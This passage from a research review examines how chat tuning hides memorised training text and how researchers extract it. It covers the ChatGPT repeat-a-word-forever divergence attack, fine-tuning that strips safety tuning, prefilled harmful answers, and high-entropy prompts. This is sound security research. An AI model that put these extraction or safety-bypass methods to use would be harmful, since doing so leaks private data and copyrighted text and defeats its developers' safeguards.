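For the web and book passages, the model received the beginning and had to continue it. Chen and colleagues counted a continuation as copied if it contained more than half of the original's tokens in the right order. The rows for stories, poems and speeches come from creative writing tasks and give the share of 11-token sequences in the output that also occur in a large public corpus. Sequences that short can be stock phrases, so these rows are weaker evidence of memorisation. For the last row, the model received the title and author of a public-domain book or poem and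 had to supply its opening.

Supervised tuning accounts for nearly all of the fall in the first two rows. This stage trains a model to answer its user, so the fall is consistent with the model no longer treating a pasted passage as something to continue. Refusals could also explain some or all of it, because the example answers used in supervised tuning can include them.

In creative writing, by contrast, supervised tuning slightly increased copying in stories and speeches, and copying fell only after the later stages. Those stages may have moved the model away from stock phrasing, which would fit Lambert's view that preference learning mostly affects style. A single figure for "the effect of chat tuning" would be misleading here because different stages reduced different kinds of copying.

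The last row is the best evidence that the task matters. The fully tuned model was nearly useless at continuing book passages, but it was slightly better than the base model at producing an opening when asked for it by title. Chat tuning had evidently not erased these openings or taught the model to refuse all requests for quotations. But the two tasks used different texts, and the requested ones are out of copyright, so a developer would have little reason to train the model to withhold them. The result doesn't show how often the model would refuse to quote a recent novel.

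Copying fell by over 90 per cent for book passages but only by about 40 per cent for web passages. Refusals might help to explain this difference, if the model was trained to be careful with books. The model's memory of the books may also have been weaker to begin with and therefore easier to disturb. The book test was also harder, because it required 50 tokens and the web test only 32. Chen and colleagues' figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

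In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the prompt but not the models' weights. They tested chat-tuned versions of Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on 50,000 randomly chosen web passages. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model would continue with the correct 32 tokens. They set the threshold at about one in nine million, low enough to include weakly memorised text. When the prompt was 128 tokens of the original passage without the chat format, between 617 and 858 passages per model passed the threshold in at least one version of the test. Putting the same passages into the chat format lowered the probabilities substantially in all three models, whatever the length of the prompt.

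The chat format can therefore suppress recall with no change to the weights. The extra text in front of the passage is probably not the only cause. In other versions of the test, Satvaty and colleagues put a whole unrelated document there, and passages well above the threshold almost always stayed above it.

However, the calculation may overstate how much the format suppresses extraction. It measures the probability that the assistant begins its reply with the exact missing words. If the assistant would first write a sentence such as "Here is how the passage continues" and then reproduce the text perfectly, the passage still gets a very low score. A refusal would also lower the score, but a model has little reason to refuse to continue random web pages. Low scores on these pages are more likely to occur because the model has started a reply instead of continuing the text.

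The remaining possibility is forgetting, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about it. The paper compares Comma, a base model trained on 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text, with a later version that other developers trained on a further 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish corpus. The extra training only modestly reduced long exact copies from the original corpus. Neither model had any chat tuning, so this result suggests that the extra training by itself caused little forgetting. It was a weak test, though, because the remaining third of the new data came from the same collection as the original data and may have reinforced what the model had memorized.

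These results suggest that chat models do not continue pasted text mainly because tuning changes the task and format. The contribution of refusals is still unmeasured. To measure it, researchers could tune two copies of a base model on the same examples, leaving the refusals out for one copy, and ask both for the same copyrighted passages. OLMo 2 would be a good candidate because its developers released all of its training data. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), its chat tuning used 939,000 supervised examples, followed by 378,000 for preference learning and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. Researchers could repeat the test after each stage and count refusals separately from replies that merely fail to match the original.

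### How far the results extend

All the before-and-after figures come from Llama 3.1, and the 70B version memorised an unusual amount. Chat tuning would probably have a smaller measurable effect on a model that had memorised less. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a base model with no chat tuning, scored 1.8 per cent on Chen and colleagues' book passages, the same as Llama 3.1 8B after supervised tuning. It is impossible to tell from such a low score alone whether a model never memorised the books or whether tuning suppressed its recall of them. Closed chatbots present the same problem, because outsiders cannot test their base models.

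The recovered books are also mostly famous ones, so the results should not be applied to books in general. For a typical title among the 200 that Cooper and colleagues tested, there was almost no memorized text for chat tuning to suppress or fine-tuning to restore.

Even for the famous books, recovery was incomplete. *Alice* came back to about 0.9 instead of 1, and no book in the 405B model got above 80.3 per cent after fine-tuning, compared with a high of 92.0 in the base model. Chat tuning may have damaged some of the memorised text, or a few hundred or a few thousand examples may have been too few to recover all of it. Because the weights are open, researchers could test this without fine-tuning by giving the base and chat-tuned versions the same book passages as plain text and comparing the probabilities of the correct continuations. Passages that were much less likely in the chat-tuned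 version, even without the chat format, would be the best candidates for text that chat tuning had damaged.

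## Off-distribution prompts: the ChatGPT experiments of 2023

OpenAI did not publish the base model behind the ChatGPT of 2023, so outsiders could not compare the model before and after chat tuning. Nasr and colleagues instead got past the tuning with an unusual prompt. On 11 July 2023 they discovered that ChatGPT behaved strangely when asked to repeat one word endlessly, and they later showed that some of the strange output was training text. Several other people noticed the same behaviour in early August but did not realise where the text came from.

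The experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to developers.

### A model that looked safe

The researchers first tried the random five-token Wikipedia snippets that had worked on open models, this time asking ChatGPT to write out each snippet and continue it. In one example, it copied the snippet, greeted the user and offered to help. In another, they gave it the opening of a passage about the BBC that stopped just before the number of staff. ChatGPT replied that the user had not provided complete information, although later tests showed that it had memorised the passage.

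Only 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens that ChatGPT generated in this test, or about 10,000 tokens, belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. OPT 1.3B, a small Meta model, had the next-lowest rate in the study, at 0.031 per cent.

OpenAI also sold a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which followed instructions but did not hold conversations. Users could give it plain text to continue. Given the same kind of snippets, it produced output that was 0.85 per cent copied text, more than 40 times ChatGPT's rate. Nasr and colleagues presumed the two models were similar in size, so the result strengthened their suspicion about chat tuning.

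Rates this low are unstable. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports a smaller test with 1,000 snippets per model. ChatGPT scored 0.08 per cent and the non-chat model 2.48 per cent. Only about three of ChatGPT's 1,000 outputs contained a copied passage, so its figure could easily have been higher or lower. The non-chat model still copied about 30 times as much, so the contrast between the two does not depend on one run.

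### Repeating one word

When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it usually repeated it a few hundred times and then diverged into unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from web pages.

One published transcript mixes memorized and invented text. After many repetitions of the word "book", ChatGPT produced a series of what look like amateur book reviews. A long list of one fantasy writer's novels matched the comparison corpus exactly. Another review seems partly invented, since its heroine is torn between a man called Fowler and a soldier also called Fowler. The researchers attributed the transcript's short matches, such as a ten-token remark about a book being dark, to chance.

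Word repetition raised the share of copied text in ChatGPT's output to roughly 3 per cent, which is about 150 times the rate in the first test and about 35 times the 0.08 per cent rate in the later test. Both increases are large, and they came from changing only the prompt.

Nasr and colleagues also point out that this was three times the rate of the non-chat model. That comparison is weaker, because ChatGPT was repeating words while the non-chat model was continuing Wikipedia snippets. In the later test, the non-chat model's rate was also nearly as high, at 2.48 per cent, as ChatGPT's under word repetition.

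The method worked only with words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. ChatGPT never diverged when the word consisted of several tokens. It either kept repeating the word or replied that doing so would not be productive. Among single-token words, the most effective produced 164 times as much training text as the least effective. Some words made ChatGPT diverge less often, and some led to less copied text when it did.

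OpenAI did not reveal ChatGPT's token probabilities, so the researchers observed the same instability in the non-chat model, whose probabilities were available. After that model had repeated a single-token word about 250 times, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 per cent after several thousand repetitions. The instability is therefore not limited to models tuned for conversation. Nasr and colleagues suspected that long repetition affects the network much as the start of a new document does. Because the method depends on how the software divides words into tokens, it has little in common with persuading a chatbot to drop a refusal.

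### What came out

Nasr and colleagues extracted over 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees. The 2025 version of the paper reports 27,171 for the same budget. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long, and several hundred others exceeded 1,000. More than 93 per cent of the passages appeared only once in the output.

The passages came from all over the web:

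- paragraphs from novels, and complete poems such as "The Raven"
- computer code, much of it apparently left in the training data by poor cleaning of web pages
- the full abstract of a paper in *Nature*, and references to hundreds of other papers
- material from dating sites and pages about guns and war
- web addresses containing random strings, and a bitcoin address, which a model could hardly produce by guessing
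- boilerplate, such as copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries

Some of the passages overlap. Four of the 100 longest contain the same text about the silent-film actor Harry Carey, so the 27,171 passages probably come from a smaller number of separate documents. In a few places ChatGPT also combined two memorised texts, for example by mixing the wording of two common software licences.

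Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 outputs for personal details. They used search patterns for phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, and had a language model flag less regular cases. They then looked up each candidate in their comparison corpus to see whether it was real. They found memorised personal details in 16.9 per cent of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 per cent contained real ones.

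The 16.9 per cent figure covers a broad category that included fax numbers, web addresses and social media handles, so it is not the share of outputs that exposed a private person. The paper says that the researchers recovered the details of dozens of individuals, but 16.9 per cent of 15,000 outputs is more than 2,500, so many of the details must have been repeats or have belonged to organisations. The 2025 version gives a narrower figure, with phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5 per cent of 15,309 outputs. Both percentages are for outputs in which ChatGPT had diverged, so neither describes its normal answers.

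An attacker also had little control over what the model produced. Repeating "book" or "poem" tended to extract literature, but an attacker could not use the method to request a particular person's phone number.

Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, but only 70 were in their corpus. The manual search accepted near-verbatim matches, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, their estimate from the corpus alone, that doubling its size would reveal only about 20 per cent more copied text, now looks too low. The search found no match for the other 344 outputs, so an attacker would have to separate memorised text from a larger amount of invented text.

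### Testing the extracted passages again

Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already revealed and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. They then gave the same openings to the non-chat model.

| | Exact ending | Exact or nearly exact ending |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.5% | about 7.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% | 84% |

ChatGPT had itself produced every one of these passages, so a lack of memorisation cannot explain its failures on the standard completion test. This conclusion does not depend on the second model or on knowing how OpenAI trained either model. A tester who relied on the completion test would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages and might have judged ChatGPT safe.

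The second model had memorised the same passages as the first, although OpenAI probably tuned the two on different examples. The text therefore most likely came from the pretraining data they shared, and the models retained it after tuning. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the memorisation would have been fairly easy to find in the base model if OpenAI had let outsiders test it.

The cause of the gap between 3.5 and 75 per cent is much harder to establish. The non-chat model, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, is not ChatGPT before chat tuning, and the two models may also differ in size or training data. The non-chat model received the openings as plain text, while ChatGPT received them as messages in a conversation. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and the percentages do not distinguish refusals from polite comments or wrong continuations. The Llama experiments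 in the previous section are better evidence of the effect of tuning, because they followed a single model through the process.

The choice of passages also affects the percentages. Long passages that emerged from a fairly small sample are probably among the best memorised, and their long openings make recall easier, so a typical memorised passage would probably be harder for either model to complete. The selection does not explain the gap, however, and if anything it favoured ChatGPT, since the researchers chose only passages that ChatGPT had produced.

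The non-chat model gave exact completions for three quarters of the passages, so testing a model with less chat tuning would have exposed most of this text but not all of it.

### The gigabyte estimate

Nasr and colleagues also estimated how much text an attacker with more money could extract, but their three estimates differ considerably. In the introduction, they suggest more than ten times what they recovered. A statistical estimate, based on how often the same sequences recurred in the output, gives at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. The largest estimate is hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

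The researchers distrust their estimate of 1.5 million because, for GPT-Neo 6B, the same method gave estimates that were too low until they had extracted about 500 million sequences. They had extracted less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

The researchers based the gigabyte estimate on the assumption that ChatGPT would keep yielding new text roughly as GPT-Neo 6B had. They had no direct evidence for this. Pythia 1.4B had lost its early lead over GPT-Neo, and the output collected from ChatGPT so far could not show when its yield of new text would also start to fall.

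"Hundreds of millions of sequences" also sounds like more text than it is, because the sequences overlap. A single passage of 1,000 tokens contains 951 different 50-token sequences. A gigabyte divided among a few hundred million sequences leaves only a few characters, or about one token, for each, so the estimate makes sense only if almost every sequence overlaps heavily with others.

If the first 10,000 passages averaged 500 characters, they came to about 5 megabytes, so the estimated gigabyte is about 200 times as much as was extracted. At the same yield, extracting a gigabyte would cost about $40,000. The real cost would be higher, because more and more of the output would repeat passages already found.

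ChatGPT had probably memorised far more than the researchers extracted. Few passages had appeared twice, and new ones were still appearing at nearly the same rate when the money ran out. This evidence supports the claim that more queries would have found much more text, which is all that the 2025 version says about larger budgets. The gigabyte figure is best read as a guess about the model's capacity. No one has shown that close to a gigabyte can be extracted with a realistic number of queries, which is the test that Cooper and colleagues propose.

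### Blocking the prompt

The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterwards, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as violations of its terms and content policy. In a test described in Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*, the chatbot warned that the request might break the rules, although OpenAI's terms did not explicitly forbid it. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, on how these attacks evolved, also mentions OpenAI's filtering of repeated tokens.

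Nasr and colleagues distinguish between a vulnerability, which is a flaw, and an exploit, which is one way to take advantage of it. The repeated-word prompt was an exploit. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised training text and that a prompt could make it diverge. They illustrate the distinction with a website that mistakenly runs database commands that visitors type in. A firewall can block messages that contain one dangerous command, but the website will still run others.

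A developer can easily block the exploit by training the model to refuse endless repetition or by filtering its inputs and outputs, but neither measure removes memorised text from the weights. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their attack no longer worked but that the general problem of divergence remained. They also recovered memorised text from the same model by fine-tuning it, without using repeated words.

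Such a block makes later test results harder to interpret. If asking a chatbot to repeat a word no longer produces training text, the model may have memorised less, or the developer may only be blocking the prompt.

### Results on other models

Word repetition has worked much less well on other models. In 2023 the researchers knew of no other commercial model on which it worked. It failed on GPT-4, OpenAI's more capable model at the time. The same team later extracted copied text from GPT-4 by fine-tuning it, so the failure did not mean that the model had memorized little.

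They also tried the method on 12 open base models. All of them diverged from the task, but the rates varied widely, even between models of almost the same size. OPT 1.3B diverged 32.3 per cent of the time and Pythia 1.4B 85.3 per cent. The models hardly ever diverged into training text, so making a model abandon the task is evidently much easier than making it recite something it has memorised.

Ko, Billa and colleagues repeated the word-repetition test on several Llama models in *Retracing the Past* (2025), using 500 prompts for each. They counted an output as a success if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from a public training corpus, after excluding very repetitive text. Llama 2 70B, a base model, diverged on 78 per cent of the prompts, but only one of the 500 outputs contained a copied passage. Prompting the same model with random Wikipedia snippets succeeded 8.6 per cent of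 the time. For an earlier Llama model with 65 billion weights, the success rates were zero for word repetition and 7 per cent for snippets.

This is the reverse of what happened with ChatGPT, where snippets produced almost no memorised text and repetition produced a great deal. If long repetition brought out memorised text by itself, it should have worked on the base models too. The results fit better with the idea that repetition helped because it made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chat assistant. A base model has no chat behaviour to disrupt, so using repetition instead of a snippet only makes the prompt less effective.

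Results from chat-tuned Llama models complicate this explanation. Ko and colleagues tested three, from the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 families, and word repetition extracted nothing from any of them, even when up to ten tokens could differ from the original. Random snippets did little better, with exact matches in at most 0.2 per cent of outputs. Losing the chat behaviour may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for this kind of extraction, or these models may not have lost it.

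A score of zero in 500 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. The models may also have memorised text despite this score, since fine-tuning recovered *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from a larger chat-tuned Llama.

Google's Gemini models are the main commercial systems with published results after ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues sent 3,750 repetition prompts to Gemini 1.5 Pro for $113 and recovered text from 23 training documents. Google then ran the same test on later models, using 125 different single-token characters, and published the results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The copied text was often boilerplate code or web content. Models that did not diverge had often refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request.

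| Model | Prompts that caused divergence | Training text found |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B (base) | 85.3% | in under 0.05% of cases |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 78% | in 0.2% of outputs |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% of tokens after divergence |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% of text after divergence |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 59% | about 0.2% of text after divergence |

The later Gemini models diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Google had not eliminated divergence by 2025. The copied share was much lower than ChatGPT's 3 per cent. Part of the difference could come from the choice of tokens, since ChatGPT's results varied greatly with the word used. It is also unclear from these figures whether repetition raised the rate of copying. Without the rate for the same Gemini models with ordinary prompts, measured in the same way, 0.2 per cent could be a large increase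 or none.

Google also ran the standard completion test on its models, using more than 700,000 training documents, and reported that Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 had memorised much less than its earlier models. If Google tested the finished chat models, chat tuning could explain some of the drop, because the same kind of test missed most of what ChatGPT had memorised. None of these results covers a model released in 2026.

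## What happens inside the model when recall is triggered

Repeating a single word made ChatGPT produce memorised text, but the same kind of prompt extracted almost nothing from open models, including some that had memorised parts of well-known novels. Researchers can measure and alter the network's activity in open models. This has let them explain fairly well why long repetition disrupts a model, but they know much less about why memorised text sometimes follows.

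### Starting a passage and continuing it

Since the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, it equals the probability of starting the passage times the probability of continuing it once started:

P(passage) = P(start) × P(continuation | start)

The following table uses invented numbers to illustrate how chat tuning could hide a passage without erasing it.

| Illustration | Start | Continuation | Whole passage |
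|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| After tuning, ordinary prompt | 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.000036 |
| After tuning, prompt that restores the start | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| The same prompt, if tuning had also weakened the continuation | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0026 |

A continuation probability of 0.36 corresponds to 50 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each. In the second row, tuning has made the start of the passage 5,000 times less likely and changed nothing else. A user would need about 19,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing the passage, compared with four for the base model. A prompt that restores the start brings back the full passage without any change to the weights.

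In the last row, tuning has also lowered the probability of each later token from 0.98 to 0.90. Over 50 tokens, this small change per token makes the continuation about 70 times less likely, and restoring the start no longer helps much.

Measurements on base models fit this picture in some cases. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave two families of base models 50 tokens of real text and calculated the probability of each correct token that followed. For four-token names of people, places and organisations, the last token was 5 to 10 times as likely as the first. For 50-token passages, it was only about 1.1 times as likely. These results are weak evidence of how hard it is to start a memorised passage from an unrelated prompt, because the prompts already contained the preceding text and most randomly chosen passages are not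 memorised.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the two steps inside a network. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a very small base model, and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it completed perfectly. To find where recall depended on a single token, they shortened each passage's prompt until the model stopped producing the memorised continuation. They then replaced the signals along connections in the network with signals recorded from a different text, to find which connections mattered most at that point.

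A set of 141 connections, 0.43 per cent of the total, largely determined whether recall began. Disrupting them after recall had begun cut the share of correct next tokens from 97 to about 13 per cent. The connections that mattered most for continuing recall had much less influence over starting it. This is causal evidence that starting and continuing differ, because the researchers changed the network's activity and observed the effect on its predictions.

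The evidence also comes from a model more than 500 times smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. The effects largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros or averages rather than with signals from a closely matched text. Their published examples are mostly short biographies of athletes, so the model may have been filling in a template as much as recalling a particular passage.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small part of the network triggers the use of memorised text, while the text itself is spread more widely. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some researchers have traced memorised text to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and others to the layers between them. GPT-Neo had no chat tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning affects the trigger or the recall of the text itself.

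### Safety tuning and the first few tokens

Experiments with harmful requests suggest that safety tuning mainly changes how a response starts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The researchers fed the same harmful answers to both versions of each model and measured how far the versions' predictions differed at each token. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

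The tuned models began about 96 per cent of their responses to harmful requests with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot". When the researchers started the base models' responses with such a phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to as little as 2.1 per cent for Llama 2, and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so tuning only had to make them start one. When the researchers instead gave the tuned models a long enough opening to a harmful answer, the models continued with harmful content more than half the time. Both tests changed only the start of the response, so the start must have caused the difference.

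Qi and colleagues weakened the safety tuning of the chat version of Llama 2 by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. After six updates to the weights, its rate of harmful responses had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Here too, the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens. Fine-tuning and unusual prompts might therefore have similar effects on a response, even though only fine-tuning changes the weights.

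One reason for the pattern is that the training examples rarely include a response that begins by complying and then refuses. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that base models already predict the later tokens of a refusal fairly well, so training has little to correct. They prove that the training signal for a token shrinks towards zero as the base model's probability for that token approaches 1. However, the probabilities they measured levelled off at around 0.5, where the proof does not guarantee any reduction, so the proof supports the explanation only loosely. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to a weaker training signal at later tokens.

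The proof should apply better to memorised text, because the later tokens of a memorised passage often have probabilities close to 1. If a developer trained a model not to recite such a passage, the first tokens might become much less likely while the later ones hardly changed. That would produce the second row of the table, but these studies did not test this prediction.

Safety tuning can reach deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe responses much more strongly than standard training between tokens 20 and 100, with an average score of 9.0 compared with 3.3. Because the standard score was above zero, ordinary tuning also had some effect well into the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety tuning of current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 measurements in support.

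All these experiments used harmful requests, and none tested memorised text. The results may not apply to memorised text, because a model can word harmful advice in many ways, while a verbatim copy must match every token. A change too small to stop the advice could still ruin the copy, as in the last row of the table.

Liu and colleagues scored whole outputs and did not separate starting a memorized passage from continuing it, so their before-and-after results do not settle the question. The comparison of base and tuned probabilities suggested earlier for Llama 3.1 could settle it if researchers examined the first tokens separately from the later ones.

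### Repeated tokens and the start of a document

The researchers who ran the ChatGPT experiments proposed the earliest explanation of divergence. During pretraining, developers usually join many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them. The text before a marker doesn't help predict what comes after it, so the model learns to ignore that text. OpenAI prevents users from entering this marker, but the researchers suspected that long repetition has a similar effect, causing ChatGPT to disregard the conversation and generate text as if starting a new document.

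For each token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query, which helps determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. When LLaMA 7B, an early base model from Meta, processed a repeated word, the word's queries in the last layer quickly came to resemble the query for the marker that begins a text. The queries for ordinary text generated by the model showed no such change.

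This evidence is only correlational, because the team did not test whether removing the resemblance would make the model keep repeating the word. The resemblance might explain why a model stops following its instructions, but LLaMA 7B emitted no training data when it diverged.

Ko and colleagues, whose word-repetition tests appeared in the previous section, also prompted models with actual end-of-text markers. The two largest base models reproduced memorised text verbatim in only about 1 per cent of outputs, far less often than when prompted with random Wikipedia snippets. This is rough evidence that resembling a marker is not enough to release memorised text, because the prompts contained many markers in a row, whereas markers normally appear one at a time between documents.

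### Attention sinks

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how repeated tokens resemble the first token of a text. In an attention layer, each token distributes a fixed total of attention among itself and the tokens before it. A large share often goes to a token that contributes little information, usually the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines attention sinks by this mismatch between attention and information.

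Yona and colleagues found that a sink forms in two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token. In Llama 2, tokens in this layer tend to attend to other tokens, but the first token stands out because it has nothing before it and can attend only to itself. One or two particular neurons in an early layer then respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's internal representation, and these values attract attention in later layers.

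Long repetition defeats the marking stage. Suppose that *k* ordinary tokens come first, followed by *n* copies of the same token. Let **v** stand for the information that each copy contributes and **v**ⱼ for the information from the *j*th earlier token, which receives a share αⱼ of the attention. For the last copy, the attention layer produces

**v** + α₁(**v**₁ − **v**) + … + αₖ(**v**ₖ − **v**)

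Each share αⱼ is at most a constant divided by *n*, so everything after the first **v** shrinks towards zero as the repetition continues. The result approaches **v**, which is what the layer would produce for a single token with nothing before it. Yona and colleagues prove that this holds for a network with any number of layers. They found that the first layer's output in Llama 2 was already close to this limit after 500 repeats.

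The calculation may also explain why only single-token words worked on ChatGPT. If a word has two tokens, each token has different tokens around it, so the output does not approach that of a single token. However, Yona and colleagues found that some groups of related tokens could also set off the mechanism without exact repetition.

The researchers tested the second stage by switching off the neurons they had identified. The unusually large values then fell sharply for both the first token and the repeated tokens, in two base models and two chat-tuned models. This is causal evidence that the same neurons produce the large values in both cases.

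In a more targeted test, they reset one neuron in Llama 2 to its normal level for the repeated tokens and left the first token alone. They report that this correction dealt with the divergence caused by repetition. Similar corrections changed the scores of three models on five standard tests by less than two percentage points, so the correction was not simply damaging the models, though these scores don't measure its value as a defence. The test supports a causal link between the sinks and divergence, but the published evidence of restored behaviour is a few sample outputs, with no divergence rates from before and after the correction.

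Later studies support parts of the account. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that repeated tokens in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, two models from other developers, had nearly identical internal statistics at every position, as if each token were a sink, though this result is correlational. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found that components in the middle layers can also turn later tokens into weaker sinks, so the two-stage mechanism is probably not the only one.

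The account is incomplete even for Llama 2, where repeating some tokens produced no sink. The number of repeats needed also varied, from about 450 in LLaMA 7B to 4,000 in the chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. The example prompts that Ko and colleagues published contain only 50 repeats. Some of their chat-tuned models may therefore have had too few repeats to form a sink, which would help explain why repetition extracted nothing from them. With so few repeats, something other than a sink may have caused Llama 2 70B to diverge in their test.

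Yona and colleagues say they do not know how sinks lead to leaked training data. Their main example is a passage about 3D printing that Pythia 12B produced after a repeated word. The passage covers the same steps as a web page in the training data but in different words, and two independently written explanations of 3D printing could easily be as similar. By the usual standard of a 50-token match, the passage is not evidence of extraction.

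### Uncertainty before memorised text

Ko and colleagues looked for a signal that would separate memorised text from other output after divergence. They used prediction entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If *p* is the probability of each possible token, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy is zero when one candidate for the next token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two candidates split it equally. At 6.6 bits, the uncertainty is the same as in an even choice among about 100 tokens.

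The researchers first examined the outputs of their word-repetition test on Llama 2 70B. In their example of memorised text, which begins with the opening of Psalm 23, a sustained rise in entropy preceded the text. Their examples of meaningless output and simple repetition had no comparable rise. But the test produced only one verbatim match, so it could not establish a general pattern.

Other prompts give stronger evidence. The researchers compared the average entropy over the five tokens before each memorised passage with the average over the first five tokens of outputs that contained no memorised text. With prompts made of random tokens, the average was 6.64 bits before memorised passages and 6.10 bits in the other outputs. With a fine-tuned model prompted with Wikipedia snippets, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 150 and about 14 equally likely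 tokens.

These comparisons are correlational, and the control is weak because it comes from a different place in the output. Entropy is likely to be high wherever a new document or topic begins, since almost anything could come next. A fairer control would have been the five tokens before a new passage that was not memorised. Without that control, the rise in entropy may only mark the start of new text, whether memorised or not.

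Ko and colleagues suggest that high entropy is necessary for recall, though they do not claim it is sufficient. It could at most be necessary when the prompt gives the model no particular passage to continue. When a prompt contains the real opening of a strongly memorised passage, a base model may be nearly certain of the next token from the outset.

They then chose prompts to raise the model's entropy. The table shows what percentage of each base model's 500 outputs contained a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens.

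| Prompts for base models | LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word repetition | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| End-of-text markers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wikipedia snippets | 7.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Random tokens | 7.4 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Chosen to raise entropy | 16.0 | 22.2 | 6.0 |

The prompts chosen for high entropy extracted memorised text at least twice as often as any of the others. This is causal evidence that the choice of prompt matters, but it does not prove that entropy is the reason, because the selection may also favour odd strings that happen to resemble the beginnings of memorised web pages.

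The researchers also tried raising the entropy only at the end of the prompt, which gave verbatim match rates of 16.4, 18.4 and 2.4 per cent. Sustained uncertainty was clearly better only for OLMo, since the differences for the two larger models could be due to chance.

Chat-tuned models were much more resistant. For these, Ko and colleagues combined the high-entropy prompts with fine-tuning on questions paired with the wrong answers. They intended this to weaken the chat tuning and confuse the model.

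| Method for chat-tuned models | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word repetition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| End-of-text markers | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia snippets | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Random tokens | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| An earlier fine-tuning method, with Wikipedia snippets | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mismatched fine-tuning, with high-entropy prompts | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

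The paper's introduction gives higher figures for the last method, 18.8 per cent for Llama 3 and 10.6 per cent for Llama 3.1, which count near-verbatim matches where up to 10 tokens may differ. By the same standard, the figure for Llama 2 is 8.6 per cent, and the earlier fine-tuning method scores between 1.0 and 2.8 per cent on the three models. Some near-verbatim matches look more like templates than copies of a particular passage. In one published example, the model reproduced the standard wording of a software download page but inserted a different program name, date and file size.

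Further tests on the chat-tuned Llama 2 suggest that mismatched fine-tuning accounted for most of the increase in extraction. Without it, high-entropy prompts and random tokens each extracted verbatim text in 1.2 per cent of outputs. With it, random tokens reached 2.4 per cent and high-entropy prompts 3.0 per cent, a difference of three outputs in 500. Raising entropy clearly helped in base models, but its benefit was barely detectable in this chat model.

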